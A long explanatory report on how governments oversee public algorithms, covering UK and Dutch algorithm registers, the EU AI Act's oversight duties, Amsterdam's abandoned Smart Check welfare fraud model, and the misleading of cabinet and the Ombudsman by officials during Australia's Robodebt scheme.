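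The ATRS started more slowly. In March 2024, a month after it became mandatory for departments, it contained seven records. Only eight of the 32 government bodies that responded to a National Audit Office survey on AI said they always or usually complied with the standard, Computer Weekly reported. By January 2025, the ATRS had 33 records. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the Public Accounts Committee complained that too few departments were being open about their algorithms. It asked for an update on compliance within six months, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*.

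The total had reached 59 by May 2025, when the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) described the rollout's progress. The new records included a tool that helps the vehicle standards agency decide which MOT garages to inspect, and one that Camden Council uses to identify tenants falling behind with their rent. In February 2026, Murray said departments were regularly adding more records.

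Nobody can calculate what share of British government algorithms these records cover. When asked how many AI tools central government was using, Murray replied that "no single mandated reporting mechanism" counted them all. The Dutch auditors could calculate a percentage because they had first asked each organisation for a list of its algorithms. Britain's public spending watchdog could do the same, and it would probably learn more by comparing those lists with the published records than by asking departments whether they comply.

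### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act will turn some of these voluntary arrangements into legal duties, but only for high-risk AI systems, which include those that assess whether people are entitled to benefits. Article 26, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This is close to what Thompson wanted for his overseers, although the Act does not require the people overseeing a system to be independent of those who want it to succeed.

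The Act also requires an organisation to suspend a high-risk system, and tell the supplier and the regulator, if it has reason to believe that using the system puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. This duty falls on the organisation, not on the official who oversees the system. In the invented council, the policy owner could be the official overseer and still need the finance director's agreement to turn off the model. She would have to persuade him, though her argument would be stronger because the council would be breaking the law if he refused without good reason.

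Public authorities will also have to register their use of most high-risk systems in a European database, and they may not use a system that is missing from it. This is a much stronger sanction than either national register has. The database will hold the name and contact details of the person who registers the system and has legal authority to represent the organisation. This need not be the person who oversees the system. Entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a section closed to the public, although people affected by those systems can have a lot at stake.

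According to the Dutch auditors, these duties were due to apply to new high-risk systems from August 2026, and to all those the government was already using by August 2030. The European Union changed the timetable in 2026. Monterie (2026), in *AP waarschuwt*, reported that from December 2027 high-risk AI must be tested before organisations use it, and that the Dutch data protection authority had told them to start preparing. The duty to assign competent overseers is in the same part of the Act and follows the same timetable. Registration depends on the same definition of a high-risk system, so in practice it will have to wait too.

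The Netherlands also has to organise its own supervision of the Act, and by March 2026 it was behind. The data protection authority urged the newly formed government to speed up, and said the design of supervision and the development of standards were among the things moving too slowly.

A larger problem is that organisations classify their own systems and have an incentive to choose a lower risk category. The Court of Audit pointed out that an organisation can avoid the Act's strict requirements by not calling a system high-risk. Organisations had classified 30 of the 433 systems as high-risk, and had carried out no risk assessment for a third of those. The data protection authority found that organisations often describe AI systems as ordinary algorithms, which would take them outside the Act.

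Many systems do fall outside it. The Court of Audit distinguishes AI, which derives its instructions from data, from algorithms whose instructions are written by people. The risk classification model learned from past applications and would count as AI, but the health inspectorate's decision tree probably would not. A simple set of rules can do just as much harm if the rules are wrong, so national registers are still useful for these systems.

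### Whether registers change anything

Defenders of registers argue that publishing information early prevents harm. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an account on the OECD's AI policy site, says that secrecy made many controversies over public algorithms worse. Developers might have found some of the risks before launch if they had shared information during testing. The Dutch interior ministry likewise hoped that organisations would classify their AI systems early enough to adjust or stop them where necessary.

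Evidence that this happens is hard to find. A convincing case would show that a reader spotted something wrong in a record and that the organisation made a change as a result. When the Government Digital Service described its progress in 2025, it gave examples of tools in the repository, but none that a department had corrected or withdrawn because of its record. It planned to assess over the following year whether the records were achieving their original aims.

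Defenders argue more convincingly that filling in a register makes an organisation find out what algorithms it is running, which helps even if nobody reads the entries. Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026) gives the example of the ACM, the Dutch consumer and competition authority. Kari Spijker, the ACM's specialist in algorithm governance, said that registration forced staff to ask what they considered an algorithm. The ACM's directorates each supervise markets in their own way, and the exercise led the authority to update and expand its internal list and ask whether the algorithms were up to standard.

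The ACM went from two published algorithms in August 2025 to 15 in February 2026. It describes some algorithms only in general terms because companies under investigation could use the details to avoid detection.

The account is credible but comes from an unusually willing organisation. The ACM set up a taskforce for data and algorithms in 2023, so it already had people to do the work. The economic affairs ministry says the ACM had about 50 algorithms, none in the two categories the government most wants organisations to register, so the ACM was volunteering information about fairly harmless systems. Spijker and her colleague Martijn Ridderbos, a member of the ACM's board, do not mention any algorithm that the authority changed or stopped after looking at it.

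The Netherlands Enterprise Agency, which gives out business grants, had published only four algorithms before it set up a taskforce to look for more. The taskforce found 38 in operation, and the agency published nine of them, including one high-risk AI system and four impactful algorithms. Some staff must already have known about these systems, but the agency's leaders now had a list. A search like this has to come before assigning owners, because an official cannot answer for a system without knowing that it exists.

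Such a record might have helped with HMRC's Child Benefit scheme. If HMRC had published one for the pilot in 2024, the record would have had to name an SRO's post and describe the payroll check. When the workshop decided to move that check, somebody would have had to rewrite the description to say that families would lose their payments before the check was made. That might have led an official to question the change. But HMRC would have had to decide that the ATRS covered the matching, and staff would have had to remember to update the record.

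The Dutch scandal is less encouraging. A register entry in 2013 could have shown the public that applicants without Dutch nationality received a higher risk score, and journalists and campaigners might have challenged the indicator years before the agency removed it. But the agency kept the indicator even though the deputy national ombudsman questioned it that same year. The CAF investigations would not have needed an entry, because they did not depend on an algorithm.

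## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and the decision to stop it

In 2019, Amsterdam began developing Slimme Check (Smart Check), a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate. With the childcare benefits scandal in mind, officials tested the model for bias before using it on real applicants. After a live pilot lasting a few months, the team wanted to continue, but the responsible politician refused, and the city abandoned the model in November 2023.

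Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. Their fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city gave the journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals.

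### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a staff member checks the application for anything suspicious and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser at the city, said that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

Smart Check was supposed to take over the initial screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

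The model was an explainable boosting machine, a machine learning model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic of an application. Staff can therefore see what raised a score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate a person's ethnic background. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

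When the model flagged an application, an employee worked through a checklist of six questions to judge whether the flag was justified. If it was, an enforcement specialist investigated and advised a third official, who decided the application.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two problems with this data. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas they normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The labels were also partly subjective, so the model could learn the prejudices of the staff who applied them.

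### Testing for bias before the pilot

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications it had received between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications to see which flags were wrong, without any consequences for the applicants.

The city had to decide what would count as fair. It chose the "false positive share", the proportion of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Other measures can give a different answer, as Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show:

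| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model disadvantaged people without Dutch citizenship on the first three measures, but Dutch citizens on the last. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data needed investigating, against 47 per cent of the Dutch ones. When groups differ in this way, an imperfect model cannot treat them equally on every measure.

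By the city's measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

The city ran the same test on its own caseworkers, which few governments do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

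To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. For people with a non-Western nationality, they gave less weight to cases where the application had a real problem and more weight to cases where it had none. They did the reverse for people with a Western nationality. Nationality was not an input to the model, but the reweighting weakened the patterns it had learned from characteristics that correlate with nationality.

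After retraining, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had not tried to correct the bias against men, which remained. Retraining also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

### What the pilot found

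The city ran the pilot from April to August 2023, though Lighthouse Reports says the live scoring of applications ran from June to August. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26 per cent, according to Çapkurt's 2025 article on legal protection against risk profiling, *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*. Applicants could opt out, but nobody did.

The bias had changed direction. Lighthouse Reports found that women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and that Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. In its own evaluation, however, the city concluded that it could not tell whether the model discriminated.

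The city's caution is reasonable, because 408 flags are too few to show whether the model was biased. If half of them were wrong and equal numbers of men and women had applied, a 22 per cent gap would mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. A model with no bias would produce a gap at least that large by chance roughly one time in six. On the same assumptions, the city would have needed about four times as many applications to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

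The sources disagree about the model's accuracy. The city's evaluation found that the model performed better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website. The journalists found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Both could be true if the model flagged more applications but a slightly smaller share of its flags were wrong. The model would still have failed by the city's own standard, because the city had wanted fewer investigations.

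Comparing the model with the caseworkers was difficult in any case. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced their screening during the pilot, leaving no human results from the same months. The Pulitzer Center account, however, says that a person also reviewed each application. Lighthouse Reports suspected that the 0.56 threshold was too low for ordinary applications, because problems had been much more common in the training data. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold, but this would not have explained why the bias had reversed.

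### Advice for and against

Several bodies approved the project before the pilot, including the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, which had helped build the childcare benefits model.

The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised Amsterdam on welfare policy. Officials presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop the project. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's personal data in this way, and that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory.

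The developers removed age and some other variables but went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because its members feared another scandal. He may be right, but the developers had treated a general objection to the project as a list of faults to fix.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally for almost two years, warned that reweighting might make the model fairer to migrants overall while leaving it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. In early November 2023 he advised the city to end the project. He argued that the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

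Amsterdam's elected city council had little say before the launch. Officials first told its members about the pilot in March 2023, after the city had been working on the model for years.

### How the alderman decided

The decision belonged to Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs and a member of the city executive. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In late November 2023 Groot Wassink told the city council that he had decided to stop it.

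The pilot was meant to show whether the model was free of bias and whether it selected applications better than caseworkers did. The openresearch.amsterdam account lists four goals: more effective detection, a smaller proportion of false positives, less bias and a more transparent process. It gives no figures for how much improvement would be enough.

Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. A model could be less biased than the caseworkers and still fail that test. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, objected that nobody can ever exclude bias with certainty, and that the question is how much bias, and of what kind, is acceptable. Her point holds even though the commission had approved the project.

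The city's audit office had raised the same question weeks earlier, urging the executive to discuss with the city council how certain they should be that an algorithm was free of bias. The executive agreed in a letter of 10 October, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), and promised proposals for the first half of 2024. Groot Wassink made his decision before that discussion could take place.

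Politics also influenced the decision. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how officials ended the project as political pressure mounted. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very hard to defend a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The pilot had not clearly shown enormous bias, so he seems to have been thinking about what he might have to defend if he continued.

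### Why stopping was possible

The pilot's end date made the decision much easier. Scoring had finished by September, so Groot Wassink did not have to switch off a running system. Unless he approved an extension, staff would keep selecting applications themselves. The benefits agency had also introduced its risk classification model as a pilot, in 2013, but ran it for more than six years.

Because the city had agreed to measure bias, the team could not call the pilot a success on accuracy alone. De Koning himself accepted that the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating. A stricter plan would have set the largest acceptable gap between groups before the launch and worked out how many applications the city needed to detect it. The pilot was probably too short to collect that many. The extra 12 months might have produced enough data, but they would also have exposed several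 thousand more applicants to a model that might be treating them unfairly.

It also helped that Groot Wassink had not built the model. The developers had spent years on it and believed they could repair it. They might have been right, but they were badly placed to judge when to give up. Groot Wassink had to answer to the city council for the result, and he could overrule the developers.

He faced little financial pressure to continue the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The annual saving of €2.4 million was only a projection, and there is no sign that the city had counted on it in its budget, so cancelling left no visible gap there.

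### The bias that continued

When the city stopped Smart Check, it returned to a method that its own tests had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, when nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

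Their criticism is fair. The pilot's results pointed to bias against the same two groups, so abandoning the model did not obviously protect either. The executive had accepted in its October letter that bias is at least as hard to detect in human decisions as in an algorithm. The city promised a report on bias in its caseworkers' decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

Berkers and Chen have a better case for reforming the manual process than for keeping the model. The city had no good evidence that Smart Check would have been fairer. But manual selection had no end date, so no alderman had to decide whether to renew it, and nobody had to prove it was unbiased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, saw no contradiction in opposing both, because the council had always said the existing system was discriminatory.

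### The five questions

Responsibility for Smart Check came with the post of alderman. In its letter, the executive described aldermen as responsible for the algorithms used in their policy areas, which for welfare meant Groot Wassink. But the letter dates from after the pilot. The model's public register entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, gives only a general email address, so a resident could not have found the owner there.

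The city received the Participation Council's warning in March 2022, although it is unclear whether Groot Wassink saw it then. He knew about the doubts over bias when he made his decision, and de Zwart had sent his advice to the city and its council earlier that month.

Groot Wassink could stop the model, and he did so against the wishes of the team running it.

His announcement came about 20 months after the Participation Council's advice. That overstates the city's delay, because the model affected no real applicants until the pilot began in 2023. Live use lasted five months at most, and the decision to stop it came about three months later.

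Groot Wassink then had to explain his decision. Two parties asked for a technical session on the evaluation. The session took place in March 2024, and the city council agreed with his decision on 17 April. The city had already discontinued the Participation Council at the start of the year.

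## Robodebt in Australia

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government used annual tax records to estimate what people on benefits had earned each fortnight, and demanded money from those who could not prove the estimate wrong. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, although an official had advised in writing before it began that its method did not comply with the law. In Amsterdam, by contrast, an alderman stopped a welfare model within months because he could not rule out discrimination.

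The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefit law and policy. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated both departments and made 57 recommendations. The Attorney-General's Department summarised her findings for senior officials, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released the summary. Holmes also referred six people for a corruption investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports the results of that investigation and describes in detail how the two departments dealt with each other while planning the scheme.

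### How income averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a claimant earns each fortnight. Income averaging means dividing the claimant's annual income equally across fortnights and treating the result as what they earned in each.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and assigns A$1,000 to each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Suppose also that her benefit was A$600 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 (these rates are invented). She would seem to have been overpaid A$400 each fortnight, and the department would ask her to repay A$5,200 that she did not owe.

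The annual total in this example is correct; only the timing is wrong. People who claim benefits for part of a year are especially likely to have uneven earnings, so the method was least reliable for the people it was meant to check. In 2014 Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging income with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and more than 95 per cent differed.

Officials had used averaging for over 30 years, but usually as a last resort, after they had asked employers and the claimant for details. That work was slow. In a year, Human Services received tax data suggesting a discrepancy for about 260,000 people but could investigate only about 30,000 of them. Its compliance branch proposed to deal with a backlog of 866,857 cases online. Claimants would see the tax office's figure and have to provide evidence against it. If they did not, the department would apply the average.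 Cases went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips that were several years old.

The calculation is simple enough for a spreadsheet and far easier to check than the Dutch risk classification model. Human Services had in effect tested it before the launch and found that it was usually wrong.

### What the figures count

Published totals for the scheme differ because they measure different things:

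- Debts raised: A$1.73 billion against more than 400,000 people, as reported by Mortgage Business. This includes debts that people never paid.
- Money taken: more than A$750 million, wrongly recovered from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).
- People affected: more than 500,000 "victims", the wider count used by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

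The settlements overlap with these sums. In 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement, mostly refunds and cancelled debts, with A$112 million in compensation. Lawyers reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and on 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further A$548.5 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that A$475 million of this is compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each.

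SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the debts raised and the two rounds of compensation, so it probably includes debts the government cancelled as well as money it paid out.

Claimants should receive the new compensation before the end of 2026 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). In September, Parliament passed the law exempting it from tax and benefit income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The company that funded the class action has appealed over its share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). Taxpayers are paying for all of this, as usually happens when liability falls on an organisation.

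### Two departments and no single owner

The main posts were divided as follows:

| | Human Services | Social Services |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Paid benefits, recovered debts and built the scheme | Responsible for benefit law and policy |
| Minister in March 2015 | Marise Payne | Scott Morrison, who also oversaw the wider portfolio |
| Secretary (head of department) | Kathryn Campbell, then Renée Leon from October 2017 | Finn Pratt, then Kathryn Campbell from late 2017 |
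| Deputy secretary in 2015 | Malisa Golightly | Serena Wilson |
| Senior manager on the proposal | Mark Withnell | Paul McBride |
| Chief lawyer | Annette Musolino, from April 2015 | Janean Richards |

Campbell and Pratt signed an agreement on 22 October 2014 about how their departments would work together. In it, they promised "a shared understanding of, and responsibility for, policy objectives and program outcomes". Social Services knew the law and Human Services knew what its computers would do, but sharing responsibility for outcomes gave neither secretary a clear duty to find out whether a particular scheme was lawful. Each could reasonably have expected the other to do it.

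### The advice of 2014

The idea came from Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch of Human Services. In a June 2014 paper, he wrote that the law was "not a barrier" and cited a section of the Social Security Act. Holmes found that Ryman had completely misunderstood the section, which allowed averaging only in specific circumstances. Neither Ryman nor Scott Britton, the manager who approved the paper, was a lawyer.

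Officials from the two departments discussed the proposal that October. One Social Services official later told the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) that she had thought it laughable, and another told it that the proposal had made him want to swear. Neither said this to Human Services officials, who seem to have left the meetings thinking that their counterparts liked the idea. Human Services officials were guarded too. When Britton sent Social Services an analysis of the backlog, Withnell complained that "now we have given away control of it!" and Britton withdrew the email.

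David Mason, an acting director at Social Services, gave the first clear warning on 7 November 2014. He wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation" and that he could not see how anyone could defend such debts in a tribunal or court. Five days later, his colleague Murray Kimber told several officials, including Wilson, that the department would drop the idea and inform Human Services once it had formal legal advice.

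The legal advice took another five weeks. On 18 December a lawyer at Social Services advised in a single sentence that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The word "may" made this weaker than Mason's warning. The Christmas holidays had started by then, and nobody passed the advice on. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, Holmes also found no evidence that Mason's advice had reached Human Services at the time.

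### How averaging disappeared from the cabinet proposal

Morrison became social services minister on 23 December 2014. A week later he met Campbell and asked for ways to protect the integrity of welfare spending. Withnell put the averaging scheme into the brief. In his first draft, he predicted that the scheme would bring in A$1.2 billion, more than enough to pay for everything else he was proposing.

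This time Social Services objected. One of its managers strongly advised Wilson against the scheme on 16 January 2015, and four days later Social Services sent its objections to Human Services. Withnell told the Royal Commission that he had understood them. By 23 January he had removed every reference to "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning", and to the need for new legislation. The brief that Morrison signed on 20 February did mention legislative change, but a reader could easily have missed that averaging was the reason for it.

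The proposal that went to a cabinet committee on 25 March mentioned neither. It stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", and ministers approved it.

That sentence helps explain how each department could believe the other had settled the legal question. Officials at Social Services had objected to averaging and then received a text that apparently no longer included it. Officials at Human Services could see that Social Services had let the proposal go to cabinet under its own minister's name without repeating the warning, and they could easily have taken that as consent.

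The evidence suggests that several of them knew about the averaging. Holmes concluded that Withnell and Golightly knew it was still part of the plan and that cabinet would be misled. Golightly died before the Royal Commission began. Holmes accepted that Wilson did not know this in March 2015, but found that she had avoided asking too closely because Human Services resisted advice and the minister wanted the scheme. A year later, at a meeting of the two departments, Britton showed slides that disclosed the use of averaging. Holmes found that Wilson was at that meeting, and Holmes rejected her evidence that she first learned of the averaging in January 2017.

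Before the launch, Human Services tried the process on 2,600 people, and about 60 per cent did not reply, far more than the department had assumed. When people did not reply, the process led to a debt based on averaged income. Staff drafted a brief for Campbell about the results, but Withnell told them it would not go to her. Holmes thought that either someone had told Campbell in person, because she preferred not to have the results in writing, or her staff were afraid to give her bad news. Neither explanation reflected well on how Campbell ran the department.

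### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The online version of the scheme started in July 2016, and by the end of the year claimants, welfare groups and journalists were attacking it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had been raising problems with her managers since early 2016, emailed Campbell in January 2017. Holmes found that Campbell did not engage with her concerns.

Human Services temporarily stopped part of the scheme, but the two accounts of this differ. The NACC describes a pause from January 2017 until after the Ombudsman reported in April. The summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet describes a narrower suspension, from February to August, for people who had received a first letter but had not finished their review. Human Services used the time to make the process easier and add a manual step before averaging, but it continued to use averaging. Alan Tudge,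 the human services minister, believed that the cabinet's decision required him to keep it.

Tudge also responded to criticism in the media by using the personal information of people who had complained, which Holmes called an abuse of power. In testimony that appears on the blog North Coast Voices, a media professional said that fewer people spoke out afterwards, "which was the intention". Claimants were among the most reliable sources on what was going wrong. By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families believed the scheme had contributed, but he did not order a full review.

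The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had meanwhile opened an inquiry. On 6 January 2017 Barry Jackson, standing in for Campbell, asked his department's lawyers whether averaging was lawful. The scheme had been running for 18 months, and nobody at Human Services had obtained legal advice on that question before. Holmes found that Campbell had work on the advice stopped because it might reveal the scheme's unlawfulness to the Ombudsman. The lawyers had produced only weak arguments for averaging. Musolino, the chief lawyer, did not put this in writing or recommend outside advice, and Holmes inferred that she knew her superiors did not want to hear it.

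Wilson and two colleagues from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. The department then asked Anne Pulford, a lawyer who had worked on that advice, for a new opinion. Pulford now accepted averaging as a last resort. Holmes concluded that the new opinion was wrong, that Pulford most likely knew this, and that she had written it under pressure from an official who wanted to justify the scheme.

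On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for its legal advice. Staff there drafted a reply with both opinions attached, but Holmes found that Wilson decided to withhold the older one. By then the Ombudsman's staff had obtained Morrison's 2015 brief from Human Services, and they asked why it referred to new legislation. Social Services sent both opinions on 1 March and falsely explained that Human Services had changed the scheme to meet the earlier objections.

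Pratt then signed a letter assuring the Ombudsman that the scheme was lawful, without asking whether his department had any advice on the point. The Ombudsman gave the letter considerable weight and concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law. Whenever critics questioned the scheme's legality again, both departments cited the Ombudsman's conclusion, even though it relied on their own assurance.

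### The PwC report and the tribunal rulings

Campbell had hired the consultancy PwC in early 2017 to work out how to improve the scheme. By June, PwC's staff had almost finished a critical report. Human Services paid the rest of the fee but never received the report, and Holmes inferred that Campbell had stopped the report to protect the department's reputation and her own. When the NACC demanded PwC's records in 2025, it received eight documents, none of which recorded an instruction to stop it. Someone could have given the instruction orally, but that would be difficult to prove eight years later.

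People could also challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 the tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Human Services did not appeal. Rulings at this level were not readily available to the public, so the department could accept defeat in one case and keep using averaging in the rest. Musolino knew of the decision by 18 May. In July Peter Hanks, a leading barrister, criticised the scheme's legal basis at a conference. Musolino emailed Campbell a summary of his arguments that evening, but Campbell took no further action.

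Later that year, Campbell became secretary of Social Services, the department responsible for benefit law. She had been hearing for months that the scheme might be unlawful. In 2018 some of the department's staff also began to doubt its legality and commissioned advice from the law firm Clayton Utz, which sent an unfavourable draft on 14 August. Social Services never asked for a final version. The Royal Commission later recommended that departments either finalise such drafts within three months or record why they decided not to.

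### Renée Leon and the halt

Leon became secretary of Human Services in October 2017 and had played no part in designing the scheme. In February 2018 Musolino, her chief lawyer, emailed her about a decision in which Terry Carney, then a member of the tribunal, had criticised the scheme. Leon replied, "Did we make an error?" Musolino told her they had not. Leon asked more than once whether the scheme was lawful, and Musolino said it was, relying on a supposed legal principle about the "best available evidence". Holmes thought it reasonable for a new secretary to rely on her chief lawyer.

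Thompson wants overseers to find out for themselves, and Leon at least tried. But she asked Musolino, who had a strong reason to reassure her, since honest advice in 2018 would have raised the question of why Musolino had not given it in 2017.

A test case brought by a claimant named Masterton finally forced the government to address whether income averaging was lawful. In March 2019 the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal practice, gave Human Services an unfavourable draft opinion for the case. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, confirmed that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

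Leon and her minister, Stuart Robert, gave conflicting accounts of those months. According to the extracts on North Coast Voices, they disagreed about a 4 July meeting where the draft opinion came up. Leon testified that Robert had at first dismissed her calls to end the scheme, the Goulburn Post reported, but he maintained that he had acted promptly. Holmes mostly believed Leon. On the day the report came out, the minister for government services, Bill Shorten, read out Holmes's conclusion that "Ms. Leon was in fact the first to take steps for that purpose" (*Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*).

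A later inquiry nonetheless found that Leon and other officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. Holmes had also criticised her. InQueensland (2023) quoted the finding that some of Leon's actions in the Masterton case were "designed to avoid public and political scrutiny of the scheme".

These judgements are compatible, because Leon acted before her minister did but about eight months after the first unfavourable opinion. In her defence, the opinion was a draft, the cabinet had approved the scheme, and a secretary can hardly abolish a government policy alone. She could still have suspended new averaged debts while she waited for the Solicitor-General's opinion. This was a realistic option, since Human Services had suspended part of the scheme for much less serious reasons in 2017.

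### Breaches, corruption findings and no prosecutions

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reported on 16 current and former officials. Its reviewers found that 12 had breached the code of conduct 97 times in total, through carelessness, lack of integrity or misleading others. Only four of the 12 still worked in the public service, and they received penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. The rest had left, so the code offered no way to punish them. Some former heads of department questioned whether the commission could investigate them, and parliament had to change the law in August 2024 before the commission could finish.

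The commission did not name anyone in the report. This protects people's privacy, but the total of 97 breaches does not distinguish an official who was slow to stop the scheme from officials who hid that it was unlawful.

In April 2024 the NACC decided to take no action on the six people Holmes had referred. After complaints, the inspector who oversees the NACC found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision and concluded that all six cases deserved investigation. A deputy commissioner then held private hearings on 35 days in 2025.

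In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the cabinet proposal, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared Campbell, Musolino, Morrison and Catherine Halbert, who had worked under Wilson.

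It referred nobody for prosecution. Courts could not use key admissions that people had made during the investigation, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Withnell and Wilson had both retired, so the damage to their reputations may be the only consequence they face. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reported that all the investigations Holmes had recommended were complete.

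### The disagreement over Scott Morrison

Holmes found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled. He knew from the February brief that the scheme needed new legislation. Five weeks later he took his colleagues a proposal that did not mention legislation, and he did not ask what had changed. Holmes also rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. In a sealed chapter, which the government has since released, she raised the possibility that he had known the proposal was misleading or had "dishonestly refrained" from asking.

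The NACC concluded that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct. He had always rejected Holmes's findings, Lewis and Jones report in *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*.

The two bodies disagree partly because they asked different questions. A minister who fails to make an obvious inquiry has done his job badly, but he is not necessarily corrupt. The NACC's conclusion is therefore consistent with Holmes's criticism that the minister should have asked, but it is much harder to reconcile with the suspicion of dishonesty in her sealed chapter.

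Officials had used averaging for decades, which gives Morrison some support. But they had normally investigated first, and the new scheme was meant to avoid that work.

Holmes was more lenient towards Payne, the human services minister, who she thought was entitled to trust the proposal's assurance. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, argues that ministers could keep insisting that the scheme was legally sound because officials had not warned them. The Australian Government's reply to the Royal Commission still placed "ultimate responsibility" on the former ministers. Morrison's case fits both views, because his officials removed the warning from the final proposal but he had already seen it.

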